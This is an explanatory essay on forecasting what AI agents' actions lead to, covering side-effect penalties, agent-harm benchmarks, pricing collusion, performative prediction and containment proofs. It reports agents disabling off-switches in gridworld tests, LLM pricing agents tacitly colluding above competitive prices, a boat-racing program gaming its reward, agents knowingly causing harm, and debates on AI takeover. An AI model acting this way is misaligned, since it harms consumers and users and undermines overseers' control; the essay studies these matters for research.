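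The measure is still less sensitive to the size of a side effect than it sounds. Suppose that a room contains many vases, each either intact or broken, and *R* is 1 for any state that the agent can reach. Breaking one vase rules out half of all combinations, so the deviation is 1/2. Breaking two makes it 3/4, and breaking a hundred makes it almost 1, which is less than twice the deviation for one vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback. But if the description of the room doesn't include the vases, breaking them adds nothing to the deviation, which is the problem of the omitted good again.

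Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. They give it a set of extra reward functions *R*ᵢ, which can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent could get under *R*ᵢ after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

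The agent's reward is then *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty/scale, where "scale" is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The team tested whether agents avoided five behaviours: trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, offsetting, and interfering.

| Agent | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation, planning ahead | 5 of 5 |
| The same, without planning | 4 of 5 |
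| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 3 of 5 |
| No penalty | 2 of 5 |

Five random extra goals were enough to produce good behaviour, which is surprising because none was chosen to protect the crate or the person. An action that ruins one goal apparently tends to ruin many. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised increases as well as decreases.

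Penalizing increases in ability matters for the off-switch test, because an agent that avoids shutdown gains ability compared with one that accepts it. The agent without planning still failed this test. It had two steps in which to disable the switch, so on the first step it compared disabling the switch immediately with waiting and disabling it on the next step. In the team's example, the only extra goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 for each step. The penalty for disabling the switch is then only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would make it 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 if γ is 0.996.

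The penalty can also block useful change. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve its extra goals. The penalty divided by the scale is then exactly 1, so finishing the task is worth 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Krakovna and colleagues similarly warned that penalizing every difference could prevent desirable changes. For each test, they also chose the β that scored best on the designer's true preferences, but a designer who forgot to mention the vase wouldn't have that score.

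### From gridworlds to larger worlds

The exact form of relative reachability, a method from Krakovna and colleagues, requires calculations for every pair of states. A world with just 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs. The method also needs a simulator to work out what would have happened without the agent.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, with large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. In this game, cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so one disturbance can spread a long way. According to the paper, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could be used in large, changing worlds.

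Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made attainable utility preservation work on four SafeLife tasks using a single random extra goal. They report that the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects, with only a modest loss in performance. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes this as an advance on earlier work, which had mostly used environments small enough to store every value in a table.

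SafeLife is a larger world but still a closed one, with fixed rules and software that can record every cell. Nobody has a complete description of the internet, or a simulator that shows what a buyer would have done without the agent's email. The experiments by Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues therefore give no direct evidence that these measures would work for an agent with a browser. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes one obstacle by allowing any scoring function in place of the *Q*-values. It also adjusts λ as the agent works and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and a low long-run rate is not enough if a single failure would be very harmful.

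### Side effects of agents that use computers

Recent studies of computer-using agents mostly look for specific harms instead of measuring everything the agents change. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a set of tasks on a simulated Ubuntu desktop. Every instruction is harmless, and the danger appears only as the agent works. An action counts as harmful if it breaks typical acceptable-use rules or compromises security, privacy or data. In one example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet went along with one of these tasks.

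*SEAM* (2026) covers everyday hazards, including allergies, drug interactions and child safety, in two purpose-built applications. The agent can spot the hazard only by combining two facts that are harmless separately. For instance, one screen might mention a guest's nut allergy and another the ingredients of a dish. According to the study's full title, agents know about the harm and cause it anyway. If so, a model's good answer to a question about harm, like the one Thorstad got, is a poor predictor of its actions.

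*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a program called AutoElicit, which adjusts harmless instructions until an agent does something unsafe. To check that the adjustments caused the unsafe behavior, the researchers ran each original task five times with Claude 4.5 Haiku. They kept only tasks where another AI model, judging from summaries, found nothing unsafe in any run. This precaution is sensible, but five clean runs of a single task are consistent with a true rate of harm as high as 45%.

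None of these designs estimates how often side effects happen in ordinary use, because OS-BLIND and SEAM put a hazard in the task and AutoElicit searches for one. SEAM also warns against comparing absolute rates of harm between benchmarks, since the types of harm differ. It recommends comparing how much worse agents do when the hazard is unstated than when it is stated.

A forecaster needs to multiply the share of jobs that contain a hazard by the rate at which the agent causes harm in those jobs. In a made-up example, one job in 200 at a business is hazardous and the agent causes harm in 60% of those, so it causes harm in 0.3% of all jobs. Benchmarks can help estimate the rate of harm in hazardous jobs, but the share of jobs that are hazardous has to come from the business.

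Whether somebody can repair the harm matters too. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests how well an agent can repair the damage, within 15 or 50 steps, in 50 situations where an agent has already caused harm such as losing data or money. This is a practical version of reachability, since a file that is recoverable in principle is no use to an owner whose agent can't recover it.

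### When the instruction names only a price and a deadline

In the hypothetical car sale, the owner asked for at least $8,000 within 14 days. To predict side effects, the owner can list the other things they care about and ask whether sacrificing each one would make a sale on those terms more likely.

| What the instruction omits | Likely side effect |
|---|---|
| Selling costs | Too much spending on adverts and repairs |
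| Honesty with buyers | Adverts that leave out faults |
| The owner's privacy | A phone number and address sent to every enquirer |
| Obligations after the sale | Promises of free repairs or delivery |
| Other buyers' interests | Several people who each believe the car is theirs |

The agent might spend $500 on adverts and repairs to raise the price from $7,800 to $8,000, which would meet the target but leave the owner $300 worse off. The last row also fits Gallow's result, because an agent that keeps a second buyer waiting leaves less to chance.

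These predictions give a direction but no probability, and they depend on how hard the sale is. The agent has little to gain from hiding a fault if an honest buyer offers $8,000 on day 3, but much more if it has no buyer on day 13. An instruction to get "as much as possible" would be riskier, because the agent could always gain a little more by giving up something else.

Some side effects occur even when the agent gains nothing from them. Once the buyer has paid, the agent has no reason to take down the adverts, so people may keep calling about a car that has been sold. The owner can prevent this by adding a sentence to the instruction, and can also ask for $8,000 *after costs* and a full list of faults. The agent can still sacrifice anything the longer instruction leaves out.

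## Allowing for people, markets and other agents that respond

Buyers, rival sellers and payment companies respond to what the car owner's agent does, and other people's agents may respond within seconds. The owner's forecast has not yet accounted for these responses. Even two very simple programs can together produce a result that neither owner expects.

### Two rules that priced a book at $23 million

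In the spring of 2011, the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking more than $1 million for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) quotes the rules he worked out from their prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

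0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, prices double about every three days. The higher price, bordeebook's, peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Profnath then cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. But the problem continued, and *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports a price of $237.19 by 23 April. At one round a day, bordeebook's price would take about 51 days to return from $134.97 to its peak.

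Both rules had a sensible purpose. Profnath's rule made it the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had to charge more than profnath because it didn't have a copy and would need to buy one to fill an order, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. But neither program checked whether its price was absurd, as Eisen remarks in a passage quoted in Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*.

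Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the spiral by multiplying their two multipliers together. Prices rise without limit if the product is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Each seller presumably knew only its own rule. The sellers' aims would have been a poor basis for prediction, because two sellers who want to profit from a book should end up with a price that somebody might pay.

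### When the pricing programs learn

A learning program changes its own rule, so we can't predict the result just by multiplying two numbers. Researchers can still sometimes predict what kind of result a group of learning programs will reach. The usual benchmark is the competitive price, meaning the equilibrium price of a single round.

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano and colleagues. The sellers were programs that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the profit from each price in each situation. They couldn't communicate, but after very long training they settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

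*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarizes a dispute about such results. Some researchers think the programs have learned to punish price cuts, while others have shown that high prices can also appear because programs stop trying new prices too early. A forecaster needs to know which explanation applies, because a new discount will start a price war in the first case but may win customers in the second.

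Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning programs with two GPT-4 agents, which set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the two prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. One version of the instructions repeated that profit came first, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs of each, the first version led to much higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge.

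The agents also wrote themselves notes between rounds. To test whether worries about a price war kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent set a substantially higher price. They report that their main results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

In these experiments the two sellers were nearly identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1. They told a "patient" agent to maximize profit over a long period.

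| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

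The table suggests that differences between sellers usually bring prices down, but Lee found that mixing models made no significant difference on average. Lee put four sellers in each market, using cheap models from four companies, and measured how much of the possible gain from monopoly pricing they captured. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of that gain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and DeepSeek's model 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none, because its prices drifted *above* the monopoly level. Two GPT-5 nano sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price and then earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it.

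How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 28 possible pairings of seven standard learning programs, 25 ended near the competitive price after 10 million rounds. Language models that chose one price per round and could see the full price history kept prices high against copies of themselves. When the models instead updated a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, using a summary of their own profits, prices moved towards the competitive level. Some mixed markets never settled on one price, because one agent kept setting a high price and the other kept undercutting it.

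We can predict the kind of result for a particular market if somebody has tested its combination of models, instructions and data. A test of an agent against copies of itself is weak evidence about how it will do against anything else. Lee also cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In areas with two competitors, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

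In the invented car sale, suppose the owner's agent and a rival seller's agent both follow the rule "be $50 cheaper than the other advert". Starting from $8,400, nine cuts take the price below $8,000. If the owner's agent has to stop at $8,000 and the rival doesn't, the rival will get the buyer. The 84% success rate came from 200 past sales, and it would be a poor guide to this one if few rival sellers in those sales had agents like this.

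### Learning that never settles

Learning doesn't always lead to a stable result, even in a simple game. Suppose two people play matching pennies, and each chooses whatever would have won the previous round. After both show heads, the second player switches to tails. The first player then switches to tails, the second to heads, and the first to heads, so both are showing heads again. They repeat this cycle forever, but each wins half the rounds, so the average payoff is $0, the value of the game.

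Galla and Farmer studied what happens in much larger games, in *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games* (2013). They generated two-player games with many possible moves and random payoffs. The players gradually shifted towards moves that would have done well, while giving less weight to older rounds. The results fell into three groups:

| Players' memory | Players' interests | What happens |
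|---|---|---|
| Short | Any | They settle on the same strategies wherever they start |
| Long | Mostly shared | They settle, but where depends on how they started |
| Long | Mostly opposed | They often never settle, and their strategies can change chaotically |

A process is chaotic if tiny differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different behaviour. Galla and Farmer found that chaos in games could involve so many dimensions that the players' strategies were effectively random to an observer. The players' combined payoffs also had calm periods and sudden bursts of change, much as financial markets do.

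The study covered only random games and one family of learning rules, so it doesn't show that any particular market is chaotic. The result can also be predictable even when the moves are chaotic. For example, two players in a zero-sum game may learn well enough that, in the long run, neither could have done better by repeating a single move. Their average payoffs then approach the value of the game, even if their strategies never settle. Without that guarantee, a forecaster who sees two agents adapting to each other should be cautious about assuming that the current pattern will last.

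### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People also respond to forecasts. Suppose a popular website publishes a forecast *f* of next month's price for a certain used car. A high forecast tempts more owners to sell, which lowers the price, so that

actual price = 12,000 − 0.5 × *f*

If the site forecasts $10,000, the price will be $7,000, and the forecast will be wrong because people believed it. But a forecast of $8,000 will come true, since 12,000 − 4,000 = 8,000.

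In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that, under fairly general conditions, there is a public forecast that remains correct after people respond to it. The outcome has to stay within a limited range and change without jumps as the forecast changes. A curve of the outcome against the forecast must then meet the line where the two are equal, at what mathematicians call a fixed point. With only two possible forecasts, there may be no such point. For example, if drivers avoid a bridge when a trusted forecaster predicts a traffic jam and crowd onto it when the forecaster predicts clear traffic, either forecast will be wrong.

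Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. The website could publish each month's actual price as its forecast for the next month. Starting from $10,000, the forecasts would go to $7,000, then $8,500, then $7,750, and approach $8,000. If owners responded three times as strongly, the price would be 20,000 − 1.5 × *f*. A forecast of $8,000 would still come true, but forecasts starting at $9,000 would go to $6,500 and then $10,250, moving further from $8,000 each month.

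Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They consider a model whose predictions affect the data it later learns from, as when a bank's credit scores influence who can repay a loan. Repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a model that predicts an average and minimizes squared error, the condition is that raising the prediction by one unit moves the outcome by less than one unit. The resulting model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might have a smaller error on its own data, for example because it makes people behave more predictably.

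A question can also have several correct forecasts. If customers trust a forecaster completely, "this bank will fail" may come true because everyone withdraws their money, but "this bank is safe" would also have come true. The forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone. When people read an AI agent's forecasts, publishing one is an action, so forecasts belong on the list of the agent's channels.

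### When exploiting a pattern destroys it

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that AI developers mostly train and test their systems as if the world wouldn't respond to them. They call this approach solipsistic. An agent that exploits a pattern in past data gives other people a reason to change their behaviour, and the pattern may then disappear. They split the effect of a change in the agent's strategy into two parts:

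total effect = direct effect + (how much others adapt × how much their adapting affects the agent)

If the second part is negative and large enough, the agent will do worse in reality while its performance on past data keeps improving. The paper proves this under stated conditions, including that the other actors adapt in ways that harm the agent. The proof doesn't establish whether those conditions hold in a particular market.

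Suppose the invented car business has data showing that buyers pay $200 more after hearing that somebody else is coming to see the car. Its agent starts saying this in a share *u* of all sales, whether or not it is true. Buyers warn each other, and eventually a share *u* of them don't believe it and offer $100 less. The average gain over all sales is then

*u* × [200 × (1 − *u*) − 100 × *u*] = 200*u* − 300*u*²

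At *u* = 10%, the average gain per car is $17, close to the $20 predicted from the old data. If the agent uses the line every time, the predicted gain is $200 per car, but the business loses $100. A small trial would therefore have been misleading.

A clever agent could model the buyers' response. In this example it would find that using the line in a third of sales brings in the most money, about $33 per car. Trivedi and colleagues don't think this works in general. No past data can show how people will respond to a powerful new system before anyone has deployed it widely. People may also respond to being predicted, so the agent has to model their model of the agent, and so on, but it has to stop at some point. With many different people, institutions and programs involved, the calculation also becomes far too large.

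A separate argument concerns legitimacy. Even if an agent could predict everyone's response perfectly, people in an open society would still expect to be able to question and contest decisions that affect them. If they can't, they may resist, find a way around the system or stop using it.

The first set of arguments makes a convincing case that an agent can't predict *every* response, but an agent often doesn't need to. Trivedi and colleagues themselves describe the ways in which people, institutions and algorithms adapt as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". Financial markets, one of their main examples, fit this description well. Next year's share prices are very hard to predict, but it is fairly safe to predict that an easy way to make money will stop working once everyone knows about it. The argument about legitimacy is mostly about what an agent *should* be allowed to do,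 and it affects a forecast only to the extent that people can resist.

### Can an agent aim further ahead than it can predict?

Some writers go further and argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can achieve. Barak and Edelman (2022), who argue that AI won't take over the world by playing "3-dimensional chess", claim that extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further into the future. They therefore expect an AI with long-term goals to have little advantage over people who use AI tools for short-term tasks. Jeffrey Heninger argues in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that some predictions about chaotic systems are impossible for any mind, so plans that depend on them will fail.

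The pinball machine shows how strict this limit is. Suppose that an error in the ball's position grows fivefold with every bounce. If we measure the position to within a tenth of a millimetre, our prediction will be off by 10 cm after about four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, gets us only nine more bounces. In general, the number of bounces we can predict is

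ln(largest acceptable error / initial error) / ln 5

so each extra bounce requires a measurement five times as precise.

Good pinball players avoid having to predict 13 bounces by catching the ball on a raised flipper, which removes the accumulated error, and then aiming again. Control theorists have shown that when errors grow fivefold at each step, a controller needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per step to keep them under control, however long the process lasts. An agent can also shield itself from a chaotic process. Thick walls and a heater, for example, keep a room warm in weather that nobody could have forecast.

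Chaos can even make control easier, because small changes have large effects. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments can keep a chaotic system close to a regular pattern.

An agent can correct its course as it goes, so it can control some outcomes that it can't predict far in advance. Correction works only if the agent can see what is going wrong, act quickly enough, and get back on course. A pinball player can't choose where the ball will be after its tenth bounce, or recover a ball that has already fallen into the hole. *Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares shaping the course of history to poker, where luck can hide differences in skill for roughly 100,000 hands, and points out that we get only one hand. But the post gives no data about history, which also contains many smaller decisions that people can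 revise.

Barak and Edelman's conclusion still partly holds despite this reply. Unlike the weather, people with AI tools who are competing with an AI can correct their course too, so the AI wouldn't gain an advantage just from being able to adapt. It would need to notice problems sooner, act faster or have better channels.

### Predicting lives and changing them

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anybody can predict what will happen to individual people. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Salganik and colleagues describe how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15 and their families, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The organizers kept some of the results secret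 and used them to score the predictions:

*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction / squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best models.

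This supports Barak, Edelman and Heninger's doubts about long-range prediction, at least with the data and methods available at the time. It doesn't show that chaos was the reason, because important facts may have been missing from the data, or 4,000 families may have been too few to learn from.

The challenge also provides little evidence about whether anybody could have changed these outcomes, because the teams didn't intervene. Suppose that six families out of 100 will face eviction next year, and nobody can tell which six. A charity that offers to pay the overdue rent of any family that gets an eviction notice could prevent most of these evictions without predicting any of them. "Few families will be evicted" would then be a good forecast, even though forecasts for individual families were nearly useless. School grades would be harder to change because no single payment fixes them. To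 find out how much someone can change an outcome, we need to try an intervention and compare the results with those of a similar group that didn't get it.

### How institutions narrow the results, and widen them

The charity in this example can wait for a notice because landlords usually have to give one before evicting anybody. Rules like this make results easier to predict by slowing events down or preventing some of them. If Amazon had capped book prices at $1,000, the two sellers' programs would have stopped there instead of reaching $23 million. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after a very sharp fall. Trivedi and colleagues note that cryptocurrency markets have no such circuit breakers, which lets interactions between trading programs go faster and further.

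Settlement services can also limit the many ways a dispute could end to a few outcomes. In the invented car sale, the owner could use an escrow company, which holds the buyer's money until the buyer has the car. The buyer and the agent might argue about almost anything, but normally either the sale goes through or the buyer gets the money back and the owner keeps the car. An appeals process can help too, for example by releasing a payment that a bank's fraud filter stopped by mistake.

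However, the right to appeal or dispute a payment also means that fewer results are final. Suppose 2% of buyers reverse their payment in the months after a sale. The forecast chance that the owner is paid in time is still 84%, but the chance that they still have the money months later is 0.84 × 0.98, or about 82%. Institutions may also respond to the agents themselves. Trivedi and colleagues report that websites have repeatedly changed their rules to deal with AI-generated content, and that users have then changed their content to get around the new rules. If a sales site bans automated messages on day 10, it could ruin a plan that had been working well.

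It therefore helps to ask who could stop or reverse a bad result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can intervene in the whole system, as OpenAI could when it found its own agents coordinating through a message board. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on rules, but none controls all the agents. The open internet has no central authority, and problems can spread through a whole population of agents.

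The same car sale could take place in any of these settings. If the owner's agent and a buyer's agent deal on a marketplace, the marketplace may be able to cancel a sale that has gone wrong. If they agree on the sale by email, the owner may have to go to court, which could take months to decide who owns the car.

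## Allowing for consequences nobody has listed

A forecaster who has considered the agent's aim, channels and side effects, and how other people might respond, will have a long list of possible consequences. The list will still be incomplete, and nobody can complete it just by working harder.

### A cup in a cupboard

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic, and found that even simple ones seemed to need an enormous number of statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. The robot's designer has three problems:

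- The frame problem is how to represent everything that stays the same. The teapot hasn't moved and the room is no warmer, but neither follows from a rule that mentions only the cup.
- The ramification problem is how to work out the indirect effects. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too.
- The qualification problem is how to state all the conditions for success. The cupboard has to be unlocked, the cup can't be stuck to the shelf, and the robot's battery can't be flat. However long we make this list, somebody can add to it.

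A forecaster who overlooks a condition for success overestimates the chance of success. An overlooked ramification may not affect that chance, but success may have worse side effects than anybody expected.

A designer who wrote a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged would need almost 100,000 rules for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Researchers replaced these rules with a default: a property stays as it was unless there is reason to think it changed. Ordinary logic can't express this default, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion in ordinary logic. If we learn that somebody moved a chair into a pot of paint, we need to withdraw the conclusion that moving it left its colour unchanged. Logicians have since built systems that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

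However, the default doesn't tell us what the exceptions are. A robot that updates only the facts its task mentions will save a lot of work, but it will overlook the spoon. Relevance also depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know about the bare patch of shelf. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Forecasters also have to stop listing consequences at some point, and they have no test for whether the list is complete.

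### Why people leave things out

The sociologist Robert Merton asked in 1936 why people so often fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the causes he gave as ignorance, complexity, error, the pull of immediate interests, basic values, and predictions that people make public.

In the invented car sale, the owner might not know about a safety recall (ignorance), or might assume that whatever sold the last car will sell this one (error). An owner who badly needs $8,000 may not think about what happens after the money arrives. One who believes in complete honesty may tell the agent to disclose every fault without asking how buyers will react. More research helps with ignorance, but owners in the last two cases have reasons not to look for other consequences. They might gain more by asking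 somebody who doesn't need the money to list them.

Lawyers have long dealt with incomplete lists. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas.

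Some gaps in contracts are oversights, but others are deliberate, because an extra clause would cost more than it is worth, because no court could check whether the condition had occurred, or because both sides expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these in the design of AI reward functions. They cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a program for points, and the program circled round the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. They conclude that gaps in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

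Law and custom usually fill gaps in a contract, so the farmer knows without being told that rotten peas won't do. An AI agent may lack this help, and a program with only a reward function has nothing to fill the gaps with. Today's language models have read a great deal about human customs, so a plain-English instruction probably leaves them fewer gaps than a reward function would. But an agent can still do something it knows is harmful.

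As in planned renegotiation, the car owner can tell the agent to stop and ask whenever something comes up that the instruction doesn't cover. This only helps if the agent notices when that happens.

### What the undecidability proofs rule out

Some researchers argue that no method could ever tell us in advance what a sufficiently general AI system will do. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to say whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program and input. Henry Rice generalized the result in 1953. Take any property of what programs *do* that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. (Properties of the code itself, such as its length, can be easy to check.)

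*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people. We could take any program *T* with any input *I*, and write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if *T* stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

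They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, because containing it would require such a checker. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, along with his own argument about predicting a superintelligence, and concludes that AI can never be 100% safe.

The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for *every* program. It doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that blocks any program it can't clear. The proof applies equally to word processors and superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without that guarantee, but they doubt that people would be justified in running a superintelligence with the same practical confidence.

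Their own example shows how much difference "every" makes. To show how hard such questions are, they pointed to some 40 Turing machines that nobody could prove would run forever. Turing machines are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, and each of these had only five internal states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the question for all five-state machines. The team reduced nearly 17 trillion machines to 181,385,789 cases and proved whether each one halts. A computer checked the whole proof.

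No single method could have done this, so the volunteers wrote many programs, each of which recognized one family of machines. Thirteen machines fitted no family and needed individual proofs. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many for any computer to simulate one by one. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the final result.

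Even for a particular program, though, we may not be able to determine whether it halts. Nobody has yet settled the question for some six-state Turing machines. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

Unlike the volunteers, an engineer can choose a program that is easy to prove things about. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose starting with parts proven to have a property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a filter can check every output of a model and replace any that fail with a harmless default. The combined system then always passes the check, however the model works inside, provided that the model always finishes. An agent that runs a model repeatedly might never finish, but a fixed limit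 on the number of steps ensures that it does.

Melo and colleagues recognize that the check is the difficult part. Somebody has to write a program that identifies harmful outputs, and with an open channel, whether an output is harmful often depends on what happens after it is sent. An email that says "the car is at my house and I'm away until Sunday" is harmless if a neighbour reads it, but not if a burglar does.

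Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that if a system can rewrite itself, a proof about one version may not cover the next. No algorithm can decide for every such system whether the next version will still be safe, which is Rice's theorem again, applied to how the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita further concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

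That seems too strong. If the filter is outside the part that changes, every later version's outputs still have to pass through it, so its guarantee lasts as the rest of the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such shields are possible but says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, so the disagreement may partly be about what "general" means.

So there is no universal checker, and a proof covers only a property that somebody has defined. Developers also don't build today's agents from proven parts. But none of these theorems rules out giving a well-supported probability, and a coarse forecast may be possible where an exact one isn't. Yampolskiy himself quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some automata have no known shortcut for predicting every cell, but their large-scale patterns can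 still be predictable.

### Having no probability at all

To use ordinary probability, we start with a list of possible states of the world and give them probabilities that add up to 1. An event that isn't on the list has no probability, which is different from having a probability of zero. Suppose the car-selling agent could raise money for repairs by renting the car out for a weekend. An owner who thinks this is impossible would bet heavily against it, while an owner who has never thought of it has no opinion. Economists call the second owner's condition unawareness.

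It might seem that we could represent unawareness by adding something to the usual model. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini prove that this doesn't work if we accept three reasonable conditions:

1. If you are unaware of an event, you don't know that it happened, and you don't know that you don't know.
2. You can never know that you are unaware of a particular event, because you would have to be thinking of it.
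3. If you are unaware of an event, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the owner is unaware of the rental, and let *A* be the fact that they are unaware of it. By condition 3, the owner is also unaware of *A*, so by condition 1, they don't know that they don't know *A*. But by condition 2, there is no state in which the owner knows *A*. The standard model assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, so the owner does know that they don't know *A*. This is a contradiction, so nobody in the standard model can be unaware of anything.

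In *“Reverse Bayesianism”* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory of how we should revise our probabilities when we discover a new possibility. The new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. In the invented car business, suppose the owner starts with 84% for a sale on target, 10% for a late or cheap sale, and 6% for no sale. The owner then thinks of the rental, and gives 5% to the car being away with a renter on day 14. The other three fall to 79.8%, 9.5% and 5.7%, and a sale on target is still 8.4 times as likely as a late or cheap one.

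The theory provides no way to derive the 5%. Keeping the ratios also seems wrong if the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. For example, learning that the city may ban diesel cars adds the possibility "scrapped because of the ban", but it also makes a quick sale at full price less likely relative to no sale. In later work, Karni and Vierø let people assign a probability to "something I haven't thought of". This is more honest than leaving it out, but the owner still doesn't know how much money such an event might cost.

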